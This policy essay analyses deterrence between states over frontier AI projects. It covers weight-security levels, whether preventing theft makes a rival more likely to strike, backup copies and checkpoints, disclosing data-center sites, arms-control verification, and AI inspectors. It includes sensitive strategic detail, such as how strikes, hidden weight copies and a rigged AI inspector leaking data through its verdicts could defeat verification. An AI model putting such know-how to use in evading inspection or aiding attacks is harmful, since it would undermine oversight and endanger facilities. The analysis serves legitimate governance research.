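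Much of the necessary hardware resembles what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to prove what firmware they are running so that a lab can detect intruders. A foreign government could use the same kind of proof to check that the license rule was still in force. Security work for SL5 could therefore also make a site easier to verify.

The owner would also be the most likely to cheat. It would have the chips in its own building and months to open them, whereas SL5's designers mostly worry about attackers with much less access. It could also use older chips that needed no license, and Barnett and Scher note that existing chips may be enough for some of the activities that worry them. Anyone who stole one government's signing key could shut down the campus, or help keep it running after that government had refused to sign. A government might also withhold its signature to win a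 trade dispute. Limiting the switch to the largest training sites would reduce the damage from such a move but would leave more computing power outside the agreement.

Governments have accepted arrangements almost this intrusive. Barnett and Scher cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the major naval powers scrapped warships, and the later nuclear arms reduction treaties between Washington and Moscow. Each side could count the other's ships or missiles, but software is much harder to count, and a government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy.

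Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. A joint off-switch would meet that condition only until one side found a way around it. The other side would then need a way to stop the project without its rival's cooperation. Barnett and Scher ask what a "palatable and viable" version of placing bombs under each other's data centers would look like. An above-ground campus with exposed transformers might come close, since a rival could disable it without planting anything beforehand.

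## Whether a rival that cannot steal is more likely to strike

A campus with well-guarded weights and exposed transformers leaves a rival able to strike but unable to steal. Some of the writing on MAIM suggests that this could make an attack more likely, because theft and attack both address the same fear. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that falls far behind in AI fears that the leader will dominate it.
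2. Stealing the leader's model would narrow the gap.
3. A state that expects to steal the model therefore has less reason to attack.
4. Better security takes away that expectation, so it raises the risk of an attack.

If this is right, a lab that protects its weights to SL5 could be putting its buildings in danger.

### Theft as a substitute for attack

Wildeford and Delaney cite theft as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. They think China very likely could steal a current American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own companies fell behind. If China expected to keep up this way, it would have less need to disable American projects.

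In a comment under their article, a defender of MAIM argued that a state is in danger when the gap between its AI and a rival's is large, however good either one is, and that stealing weights is therefore "arguably a type of maiming attack". Theft closes the gap by helping the laggard catch up, much as sabotage does by holding the leader back. The commenter also said that making projects harder to steal from is one of the developments that could erode mutual vulnerability.

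Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the best models. They present this as a plausible consequence of rational self-interest and cite no case of it. Their warning covers sabotage as well as theft, so Russia might not be desperate if it could still sabotage a training run, though good security tends to block both.

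Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a partial parallel. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off Japan's supply of American oil, which Japan's armed forces depended on, and Japan attacked that December. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), cites Japan as a country that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race would feel similarly desperate.

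Mueller also describes a much calmer China, a "fast follower" that lets the Americans reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and expects to use it better. That China would prioritize espionage and might consider an attack counterproductive, since it would wreck the labs it was copying from. This is probably the best support for the argument's third step, because it gives a successful thief a positive reason not to attack the labs.

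### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival rates domination by the leader as a loss of 100. If it steals the model and reaches rough parity, it loses 20. If it strikes, it loses 50 from sanctions, retaliation and the risk of a wider war, and the strike has an 80 percent chance of success. If the strike succeeds, the rival loses another 10 because the leader keeps some of its advantage. If it fails, the rival loses a further 100.

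The expected loss from a strike is 50 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 100) = 78. If *q* is the rival's chance of stealing the model, the expected loss from waiting is 20*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 80*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.275, so the rival strikes if it thinks its chance of stealing the model is below about 28 percent.

If the lab's security is poor and the rival has an 80 percent chance of stealing the model, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 36, and a strike makes no sense. If the lab cuts that chance to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to 92 and the rival attacks, even though the lab has done nothing hostile and its site is as easy to hit as before.

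The result depends heavily on how much a strike costs the attacker:

| Cost of a strike | Expected loss if the rival strikes | Rival strikes if its chance of theft is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 | 65% |
| 30 | 58 | 53% |
| 40 | 68 | 40% |
| 50 | 78 | 28% |
| 60 | 88 | 15% |
| 70 | 98 | 3% |
| More than 72 | More than 100 | It never strikes |

If the rival expected to lose 70 by striking, the lab could make the same improvement in security without provoking an attack. Fear of retaliation could raise that expected loss. An 8 percent chance of a nuclear war that the rival considered ten times as bad as domination would add 80 by itself, and the rival would then wait even if it had no hope of stealing anything.

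The strike also has to be effective. If its chance of success is 66 percent instead of 80, the rival strikes only when its chance of theft is below about 12 percent. If the strike's chance of success is below 56 percent, the rival never strikes. MIRI argues that attacks would mostly delay a project. If a successful strike left the rival with a loss of 40 instead of 10, because the leader would soon rebuild, the expected loss from striking would be 102 and the rival would again do better to wait. Better security therefore provokes an attack only if the rival expects the strike to do it fairly little harm, to be likely to succeed and to be hard for the leader to recover from.

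In the example, the rival must choose between stealing and striking, but a real government could try theft first and strike only if the theft failed. If it learned of the failure in time, it would strike, since 78 is still less than 100. If theft had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of a strike would be 20 percent. Lowering the chance of successful theft to 10 percent would raise the chance of a strike to 90 percent. Any improvement in the lab's security, however small, would therefore make a strike more likely.

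A rival choosing between stealing and striking relies on its own estimate of *q*, which could be wrong. A spy service that has already broken in may be too confident about its next attempt. Advertising an SL5 certificate lowers the rival's estimate more than having the same defenses without publicizing them.

### What the thief still lacks

A rival that steals a model still needs chips and engineers to use it. If the leader can run 100,000 copies of an AI researcher and the rival has a tenth of the computing power, the rival can run 10,000. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that theft could stop a leader from getting far ahead, but only if the rival is skilled enough to use and improve the model.

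This is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's own example. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* uses Russia as an example of a thief with too few chips to compete with OpenAI in selling access to a stolen model. The same shortage would limit what Russia could do with the model at home. If theft reduced Russia's loss only from 100 to 80, Russia in the worked example would strike even when certain of getting the weights, because 80 is still more than 78, so leaving the weights poorly guarded would not protect the campus. The argument fits China much better because it has large AI companies that could put a stolen model to work.

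Weights also reveal little about how to build the next model. Banerjee expects a thief to learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief might get secrets by asking the model. The most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee thinks that if such a model made research five times as fast, stealing it would make it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead.

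A rival that steals the leader's model might not stay level for long. Suppose the model makes the leader's research five times as fast but the thief's only twice as fast, because the thief has fewer chips. The leader then gains three months' worth of ordinary progress on the thief every month, so four months after the theft the thief is a year behind again.

The thief could steal the next model too, but the lab would probably have tightened its security after discovering the first theft. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. A rival that needed three successful thefts in a row to avoid domination would need about a 65 percent chance of success in each to have a 28 percent chance overall. So even if a lab loses one model, its rival may still be unlikely to keep up.

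In 80,000 Hours' interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo gives more weight to what the thief gains. He says a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even if the developer soon has something better. A country can gain years of progress this way and still be losing the race, and its fear of domination depends on whether it is behind.

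A rival that can't steal weights may also keep up by other means. Lawfare reports a dispute over how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distilling American models. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't think distillation could explain away the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3. If Chinese labs can get that close to American ones largely through their own work, losing the option of theft would not leave China facing domination, as the argument that it would become more likely to strike assumes.

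### What theft does to the race

Theft could make the AI race more dangerous even if it made a strike less likely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals the weights of a leading American model, setting off a sprint to copy and scale up the system. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on the Chinese project. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates a gap in the four-step argument, which covers only what the laggard does after a theft, not how the leader responds.

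The leader may also lose its freedom to be careful. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They find that states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. A state with a clear lead may find it rational to pause, sometimes even while the other keeps racing.

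A simplified version shows why. Suppose both states are pausing, and let a safe win be worth 1 and a safe loss 0. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 0.9. If it raced, its expected payoff would be at most 0.85, because racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, so it has no reason to race.

Now suppose theft brings the two states level, so that the former leader's chance of winning falls to 50 percent. If racing would guarantee victory, the former leader gains by racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. A state that preferred to pause before the theft might therefore prefer to race after it. Stealing real weights wouldn't close the whole gap, since Roussel and colleagues' measure of capability also includes computing power and GDP, but closing part of it would still make racing more attractive.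 Similarly, Anthropic could delay its next model by six weeks at much less risk with a six-month lead than with a one-month lead.

A theft might also provoke the leader to attack the thief. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios for preventive war and judge such a war unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state that had just lost its monopoly to a thief would have a motive to bomb the thief's data centers before the stolen copy became useful. Weak security at American labs could therefore make China less likely to strike them, but make the United States more likely to strike Chinese data centers.

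Stolen copies may also spread, as Pakistan's stolen centrifuge designs did. Banerjee suggests that a thief could sell a frontier model to other states for $100 million or more, though he doubts it would be worth that much if free models were only a few months behind. Each buyer might feel less threatened by the leader. But Nevo worries most about misuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible remains just as dangerous after its developer has built a better one.

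### Making domination less frightening

The worked example assumes that the rival is certain the leader's project will end in domination. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that AGI would give any country that power over a nuclear-armed state. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation it could never rehearse. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon does not expect an American or Chinese lead in AI to change this.

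Leaders may not accept Fearon's argument, however. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that an adversary could doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. A government that gave each of these an 80 percent chance, conditional on the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at about 51 percent. In the worked example, a rival with no hope of theft strikes only if it puts the chance of domination above about 73 percent, so these fairly modest doubts would be enough to prevent the attack.

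The United States can try to increase those doubts without leaving any weights exposed. Patell and Guest suggest making public commitments and instructing AI models, in the documents that govern their behavior, to respect other countries' sovereignty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint and assurance over threats of preventive war. But today's promise has to bind a later government with far more power and perhaps different aims. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be hardest if the United States were certain to gain such power alone, and more feasible while its adversaries remained unsure.

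Mueller mentions technology exchange between American and Chinese companies as another form of reassurance. Like theft, it would narrow the gap, but the leader could decide what to share and when, and could stop if China broke the agreement. It would also strengthen China, so American officials who want to win the race would probably reject it.

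## Backup copies of the weights

A missile can destroy a campus, but the owner keeps the trained model if a copy of its weights survives elsewhere. A rival that relies on the threat of a strike therefore wants the owner to hold few copies. The owner's security staff also want few copies, because each one is another target for theft. RAND warns that a lab with otherwise comprehensive security can still have its weights stolen through a less secure copy.

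Suppose that each site with a copy has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it to thieves, and that a strike on any one site has a 66 percent chance of success. If the sites are independent and the rival knows where they all are, the risks change with the number of copies as follows:

| Sites with a copy | Chance of a theft in a year | Chance that strikes on every site destroy every copy |
|---|---|---|
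| 1 | 2% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 29% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

Going from one copy to three raises the risk of theft by four percentage points and lowers the rival's chance of erasing the model by 37. An owner who feared a strike at all would probably accept that trade.

### Security rules and the number of copies

RAND's rules on copying get stricter with each security level (SL). At SL2, researchers may still make untracked copies, as long as the copies stay on protected servers. At SL3, the lab keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers. Anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. SL5 confines every copy to an isolated network or to sealed hardware.

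Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that some researchers still had weights on their own machines and laptops, though she expected labs to move them all into data centers. A lab in that position couldn't tell a foreign government how many copies it had. Better security would give it a reliable count and leave fewer stray copies that could survive a strike.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a similar effect because it requires each weight enclave to be in a single facility. But it doesn't limit the number of enclaves, so a lab can follow the draft and still send a backup copy of the weights, on an encrypted drive, to an enclave a thousand miles away.

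Neither document settles whether a lab should keep backup copies of its weights. RAND deals only with theft and excludes the model's availability from its scope. The backup tools it lists at SL1 are for recovering from compromised devices and accounts. Thiergart and colleagues make availability a goal, but the first version of their document doesn't require backups or a second storage site.

Later versions will probably require backups, because Thiergart and colleagues plan to build on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest set of security requirements for unclassified cloud services. RAND already asks for equivalent measures at SL4. FedRAMP High requires backups and a second storage site far enough from the main one to escape the same threats, which, according to the government's guidance, include hostile attacks. A lab that follows ordinary federal practice could therefore have a copy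 of its weights that survives a missile strike on its main site.

An encrypted backup is useful only if its key survives too. At SL5, RAND wants lost keys to be unrecoverable, so losing the key means losing the data permanently. If the only key were inside hardware at the main campus, a strike there would also make the off-site copy worthless. The owner can avoid this by encrypting the backup with a separate key held at the second site, but that gives thieves another key to steal.

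### Why owners want more copies

An AI company needs many copies of a model's weights to serve its customers. A model with 2 terabytes of weights needs at least ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, or about 16 with room for customers' requests. A site with 24,000 such chips could hold 1,500 copies in working memory, and a company with customers around the world has many sites. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI data centers keep data in several layers of storage and may share models with outside parties.

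For SL5, RAND suggests putting each of these copies in a sealed, tamperproof device that can run the model but can't output its weights. As far as RAND's researchers knew, no such device existed in 2024. A lab that keeps its strongest model for internal use avoids most of this problem because it can run the model at one or two sites. MAIM is mainly about this kind of model, so customers' demands may matter less to the dispute than they first appear to.

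Backups are harder to give up because they protect against accidents and mistakes. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data center destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which the government had not backed up because there was so much data. Model weights are hundreds of times smaller, so their size wouldn't justify an AI lab's failure to back them up. In 1998, someone at Pixar accidentally deleted most of the files for *Toy Story 2*, and the studio found that its backups had failed. It recovered the film from a copy on an employee's home computer. RAND's SL2 forbids a lab to keep weights on such a computer.

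Backups also protect against covert sabotage. MIRI's argument that sabotage usually causes only short delays assumes that developers can return to an earlier saved version. Good backups therefore weaken the threat of sabotage as well as the threat of a missile strike. For the software that protects the weights, RAND recommends a read-only reference copy that staff compare with the version in use. Comparing the weights with a similar copy would show whether anyone had altered them.

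However, backups can leak if they are handled carelessly. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data online, including backups of two employees' computers.

### Checkpoints

A copy of a finished model preserves everything the training achieved. If a strike interrupts training, the surviving progress depends on checkpoints, snapshots from which a run can resume. Developers make them because large runs often fail. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, or about one every three hours.

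A checkpoint is much bigger than the finished weights. The usual training method keeps two running averages for every weight. A checkpoint typically stores the weight and both averages in 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes in total, while a finished weight takes 2 bytes. If the finished model is 2 terabytes, a checkpoint is about 12 terabytes.

Labs keep checkpoints close to the chips so they can save and reload them quickly. A strike could destroy the checkpoints along with everything else at the site. Amazon customers lost data this way if they had stored it only in one of the damaged zones in the UAE.

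Copying a 12-terabyte checkpoint to another site takes less than three hours at 10 gigabits per second. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second it would take three years, so a lab that followed the SL5 draft would have to send a drive by courier. If each trip has a 0.1 percent chance of interception, daily trips over a 90-day run carry about a 9 percent chance of at least one interception. Weekly trips would reduce that to about 1 percent, but a strike could then destroy up to a week of training progress. Encryption should protect an intercepted drive, but if it failed, a thief with enough chips could finish training the model.

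### A campus destroyed halfway through training

In this example, a training run needs 24,000 chips for 90 days. On day 45, a missile destroys the campus and every checkpoint on it. The owner loses seven days of training if a courier last took a checkpoint off-site on day 38, and all 45 days if there is no off-site checkpoint. The table shows how late the model would be in each case, assuming that training speed is proportional to the number of chips.

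| What replaces the campus | Delay without an off-site checkpoint | Delay with one from day 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 chips, ready in a week | 52 days | 14 days |
| 12,000 chips, ready in a week | 142 days | 66 days |
| 6,000 chips, ready in a week | 322 days | 170 days |
| 24,000 chips, ready in a year | 410 days | 372 days |

A checkpoint helps most when the owner has a spare campus, where it cuts the delay from over seven weeks to two. An owner that has to rebuild for a year saves only 38 days out of 410. By IAPS's six-month test for meaningful sabotage, the checkpoint changes the outcome only in the 6,000-chip case. In the other cases, whether the strike achieves much depends on the replacement chips.

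Rebuilding might also take longer than the owner expects. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that China would delay shipments of generators, transformers and other parts needed to repair disabled American data centers, especially if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. China could lengthen an outage this way without a further attack, and an off-site checkpoint would not prevent the delay.

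Off-site checkpoints also change when a rival would want to strike. Without them, a strike destroys all the training done so far, so the rival has a reason to wait until the run is nearly over, though it risks waiting too long. If the lab saves a checkpoint off-site every week, a strike destroys at most a week of training, and the rival gains little by waiting.

If a missile strikes the day after a 90-day training run ends, an owner who has already sent a copy of the finished model elsewhere loses a place to run the model and the means to train the next one, but none of the completed training. Without a copy, the owner also loses all 90 days of training, which a copy on a single drive in another building would have preserved.

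### An agreed limit on copies

Two governments could agree to keep each frontier model's weights at no more than two declared sites, both above ground. The rival would know which sites to strike, and the owner's security staff would have only two to guard. A limit of one site would suit the rival better, but an owner would be reckless to accept it because a single fire could destroy the model.

Checking the agreement would be close to impossible. Inspectors could visit the declared sites, but a third copy would fit on a drive in somebody's desk. At 4 bits per weight, which RAND considers enough for decent performance, a 2-terabyte model with 16-bit weights shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data, so an inspector who found the card couldn't tell what was on it. The lab might also have decoys, because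 RAND suggests planting fake weights on a poorly protected server to catch intruders.

A lab that hides even one copy of its weights defeats a limit on copies. Arms control can usually withstand a little cheating, because a country gains almost nothing by hiding one missile out of a thousand. With weights, a suspicious rival would have to assume that a hidden copy existed, and would plan as if there were no agreement.

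Sealed hardware might make it possible to count the copies reliably. If a model were trained, stored and run only on devices that couldn't output the weights, and each device could prove what software it was running, the two governments could keep a list of the devices that would account for every copy. RAND leaves open whether such devices should be able to pass the weights to one another. If they couldn't, a device that survived a strike could keep running the model, but its owner couldn't use it to make more copies.

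However, RAND also acknowledges that training inside such a device may not be feasible. If it isn't, the weights would first exist on an ordinary isolated network, where the owner could copy them before the count began. The owner could also try to break a device open, as with the joint off-switch.

### Limiting chips instead

Chips are far easier to count than copies. The 24,000 chips in the example would fill 3,000 servers and draw about 40 megawatts, and only a few companies in the world can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's power will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its models are. They want governments to track high-end chips, partly through features that report a chip's location, and to verify that owners have retired their obsolete ones. They propose this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but a rival could also use the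 same records to judge how much use an owner could make of a hidden copy.

Someone with a hidden copy could still run the model on 16 chips, which fit in two servers in a cabinet and use about as much electricity as 20 American homes. That might be enough for a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon, so counting chips can't replace guarding every copy against theft. Counting chips is much better suited to the main danger MAIM is meant to prevent, a huge automated research staff, because 16 chips can do only a tiny fraction of the work of 24,000.

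A rival that trusted the count of the owner's chips could accept an encrypted backup in a well-guarded vault, since a strike on the main campus would still remove most of the owner's ability to use the model. The count would have to include the chips that serve customers, because a company with several hundred thousand of those could load the backup onto them within days of losing its training campus.

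## Publishing site locations and layouts or keeping them secret

A rival can't count an owner's chips, or threaten to destroy them, without knowing where they are. Mutual vulnerability, in which each side can disable the other's AI projects and both know it, requires each side to know where the other's projects are, roughly what they do and how far along they are. Otherwise, a side may miss a rival's bid for dominance, or bomb a data center used only to answer customers' questions.

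If only one of a company's ten campuses is doing dangerous research, a rival that strikes one at random has a 10 percent chance of stopping it. To be certain, the rival would have to strike all ten. A company that accepts being open to a strike has some reason to tell its rival which campus is doing the research, because the other nine might then survive. But a thief could use the same information to find the best model.

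The rival also has to find out in time. Barnett and Scher argue that rivals must be able to detect and respond to dangerous work in less than the "breakout time", the time a country would need to advance secretly past the permitted level of AI.

### What satellites and permits already show

Anyone can look up many of the world's largest AI data centers online. The research group Epoch AI publishes a free database that in late November 2026 covered 99 sites, with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overheads. The largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, followed by Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts.

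Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by the combination of outdoor cooling units, a row of backup generators, and a substation. They then count and measure the cooling fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips. American companies need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Local governments put many of these documents online.

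The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts. The exact figure would hardly matter to a striker, but it would matter to an inspector checking a limit on chips, because an owner could hide tens of thousands of extra chips within the margin of error. Some errors are larger, as when Epoch's analysts mistook a Microsoft site's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

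Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. According to its *AI data centers*, coverage in September was 44 percent across 86 sites. The 13 sites added since then raised coverage by only about two percentage points while the industry kept growing. Many of the missing sites are probably small. Intelligence services presumably know of more sites, and companies can buy better data. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to businesses.

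China publishes less than the United States, but its large sites are visible too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. Two of its three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need. Analysts inferred that individual buildings were running from traces of motion on the fans and, in one case, from cars parked outside. They estimated the site's power at 170 megawatts in August 2026.

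A data center's roof hides who is using the chips as well as what they are computing. AI companies rent much of their capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch says the arrangement at a given site is often secret.

### Which information can be public

The table separates six kinds of information about a site. The ratings are inferences from how strikes, inspections and thefts work.

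| Information | Value to a striker | Value to an inspector | Value to a thief | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Essential | Essential | Low | Everyone |
| Power supply | High | High for total capacity, low for weak points | Low | Everyone for the total, nobody outside for weak points |
| Building layout | Moderate | High | High for the interior | Everyone for the exterior, inspectors for the interior |
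| Network design | High for hackers, low for missiles | Moderate | Very high | Nobody outside |
| Staff names | Low | Low | Very high for people with access to weights | Nobody outside, for those people |
| Workload | Very high | Essential | Moderate in outline, very high in detail | Inspectors, in outline only |

Publishing the location gives up very little security. A campus takes up to two years to build and is visible throughout, and an address doesn't help a hacker who works from another continent. Secrecy has also failed in practice, as Iran's map of the UAE campus showed.

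Publishing details of a site's power supply needs more care, because anyone can read them, not just the rival government. The total capacity shows how large a project the site could support, and Epoch already estimates it. A list of the transformers that have no spares would mainly help attackers like the gunmen who shot at the California substation in 2013, since a major state could probably identify the important transformers from its own satellite images.

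Inspectors would need to see inside the buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests following the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities against their declared designs. At a data center, such a check could reveal hidden rooms with undeclared chips. A declared floor plan would also be useful to a burglar, so the owner could show inspectors the walls and doors but withhold the positions of alarms and the routes of data cables.

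A network diagram is one of the most useful documents a hacker could steal, and a spy service could use a list of the 50 people who can reach the weights to choose whom to recruit. An inspector can find out whether a site is doing forbidden work without either document. Researchers' names are harder to hide because many of them publish papers, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states gather information on AI scientists' professional activities to learn about rival projects. A lab could leave its researchers' names public and conceal only who has custody of the weights.

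A worried rival cares most about what a site's computers are running, which is also the hardest thing to disclose safely. Detailed records of a training run would reveal much of how the model was trained. A statement that the site isn't doing automated AI research would tell a thief almost nothing, but the rival would have no reason to believe it without proof.

### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

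Governments have had to decide how much to reveal about their weapons for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to defeat. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states don't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

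In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitoring exposes it if it doesn't. Let *S* be what the agreement saves the two sides together, which is the most they can use to reward compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains from the new weapons compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the agreement can deter cheating if

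(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, since success also reveals the cheating. If *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *λ* is 5 percent, monitoring needs about a 16 percent chance of catching a violation in each period. If *λ* is 10 percent, it needs about a 44 percent chance. The faster a state could break out, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be, which is a problem for an agreement about AI.

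The other condition is a maximum on how much monitoring can reveal. The watching state may learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep to the agreement. The state under inspection anticipates this and refuses to be monitored.

In Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he obstructed inspectors who wanted to see his palaces and the office that handled his personal security. That office was also responsible for concealing the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the CIA had placed people on inspection teams and was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

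The naval treaties between the world wars did not require inspections because spies and newspapers could count battleships under construction. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required them, and no similar agreement was reached. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had.

### When exposure to attack is the purpose

In Coe and Vaynman's account, states refuse inspection because it could help an enemy attack them. MAIM's supporters, however, want each side to be able to attack the other's AI projects. If a rival can already strike a campus, publishing the address barely changes the rival's chances in a war, so the owner loses little.

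The owner still needs the rival not to attack while the owner is complying. The rival's reason to strike is the chance of success times the harm it fears from the project, which it weighs against the risk of war. If an inspection reveals enough about the buildings to raise the chance of success from 66 to 80 percent, but also halves the harm the rival fears, the rival's reason to strike shrinks by about 40 percent. Inspections should therefore reveal as much as possible about what a site is doing and as little as possible about its weak points.

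Fear of theft can then prevent an agreement, as fear of attack did in Iraq. An inspector who left with the weights would improve the rival's position in the race, and an owner who expected that would keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman find inspection easiest when few other secrets are in the same place as the thing being inspected. A nuclear inspector can weigh a drum of uranium without being able to leave with it, but a frontier campus is close to the worst case because the model that inspectors want to know about is also what a thief wants to take.

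Owners can at least keep unrelated secrets away from their AI data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends building these data centers away from sensitive military sites and from data centers that do other work. This advice counts against the proposal for the US Department of Defense to guard government-owned SL5 sites, if that would mean putting them on military bases. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran illustrates the difficulty of inspecting such bases. It allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman point out that access to those bases could have given the United States targeting information.

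A lab that keeps its model weights in two SL5 enclaves has fewer places to guard and fewer to show an inspector. Scher and Thiergart consider it very hard to monitor everything a model does, and think the most promising approach is to secure its weights and keep them at a few monitored locations.

### Overflights

Overflights can show the outside of a site with almost no risk of theft. Flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, used unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors. The country being observed could inspect the plane and put its own people on board. Hendrycks and colleagues present the treaty as a model for sparing ordinary AI services from sabotage.

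The Open Skies Treaty limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, about the same as the commercial satellite images Epoch uses to count cooling fans, so ordinary photographs from overflights would add little. Infrared sensors on a low-flying aircraft could add more by showing which halls were giving off heat and helping a rival spot undeclared sites. But they wouldn't show whether a hot hall was being used to train a new model or serve customers. The politics are also discouraging, since the United States left the treaty in 2020, Russia left in 2021 and China never joined.

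### Tamper-evident cameras

Cameras can record chips entering and leaving a building. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with sealed cameras built so that inspectors can tell if someone has opened them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes cameras at data centers to show that nobody has removed or altered the chips.

The SL5 draft's ban on cameras in protected rooms would keep out a foreign government's cameras too. The two sides could instead put cameras at the loading docks and outside the doors, where they would still record every server that came or went.

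A hacked camera could in principle carry out a small amount of stolen data in its pictures. One 100-kilobyte picture every ten minutes comes to about 430 megabytes a month, less than 1 percent of the 50 gigabytes that RAND would allow out of an SL5 network. The owner could remove this risk by keeping the camera off the lab's network.

Governments could install such cameras now. Scher and Thiergart expect low-tech methods to be critical if states need to verify an agreement soon. But a camera can show only that 24,000 chips are still in the building.

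### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

To learn what the chips are doing, an inspector must be able to see everything but disclose almost none of it. Negotiators solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

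Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI system read a lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the facility is creating dangerous new models. They argue that human inspectors are less suitable because they might learn or leak secrets, while an AI inspector might reveal only its verdict.

A weekly yes-or-no verdict carries one bit of information, or 52 bits a year. Even if a spy had rigged the inspector to leak secrets through its verdicts, it would take almost five years to send a common 256-bit encryption key and about 300 billion years to send 2 terabytes of weights. But the inspector might also have another way to send data. The owner would want to be sure that it didn't, and the rival would want to be sure that the owner hadn't altered the inspector or shown it fake records. Both would have to trust the hardware it ran on.

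That hardware isn't ready. The main approach uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can produce signed proof of which code they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that using them to verify the work of AI chips for a treaty still requires research and development. It considered Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product because the protected area is on the AI chip itself. In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon sold protected environments for general computing but did not offer customers this kind of proof through their main services for running AI models.

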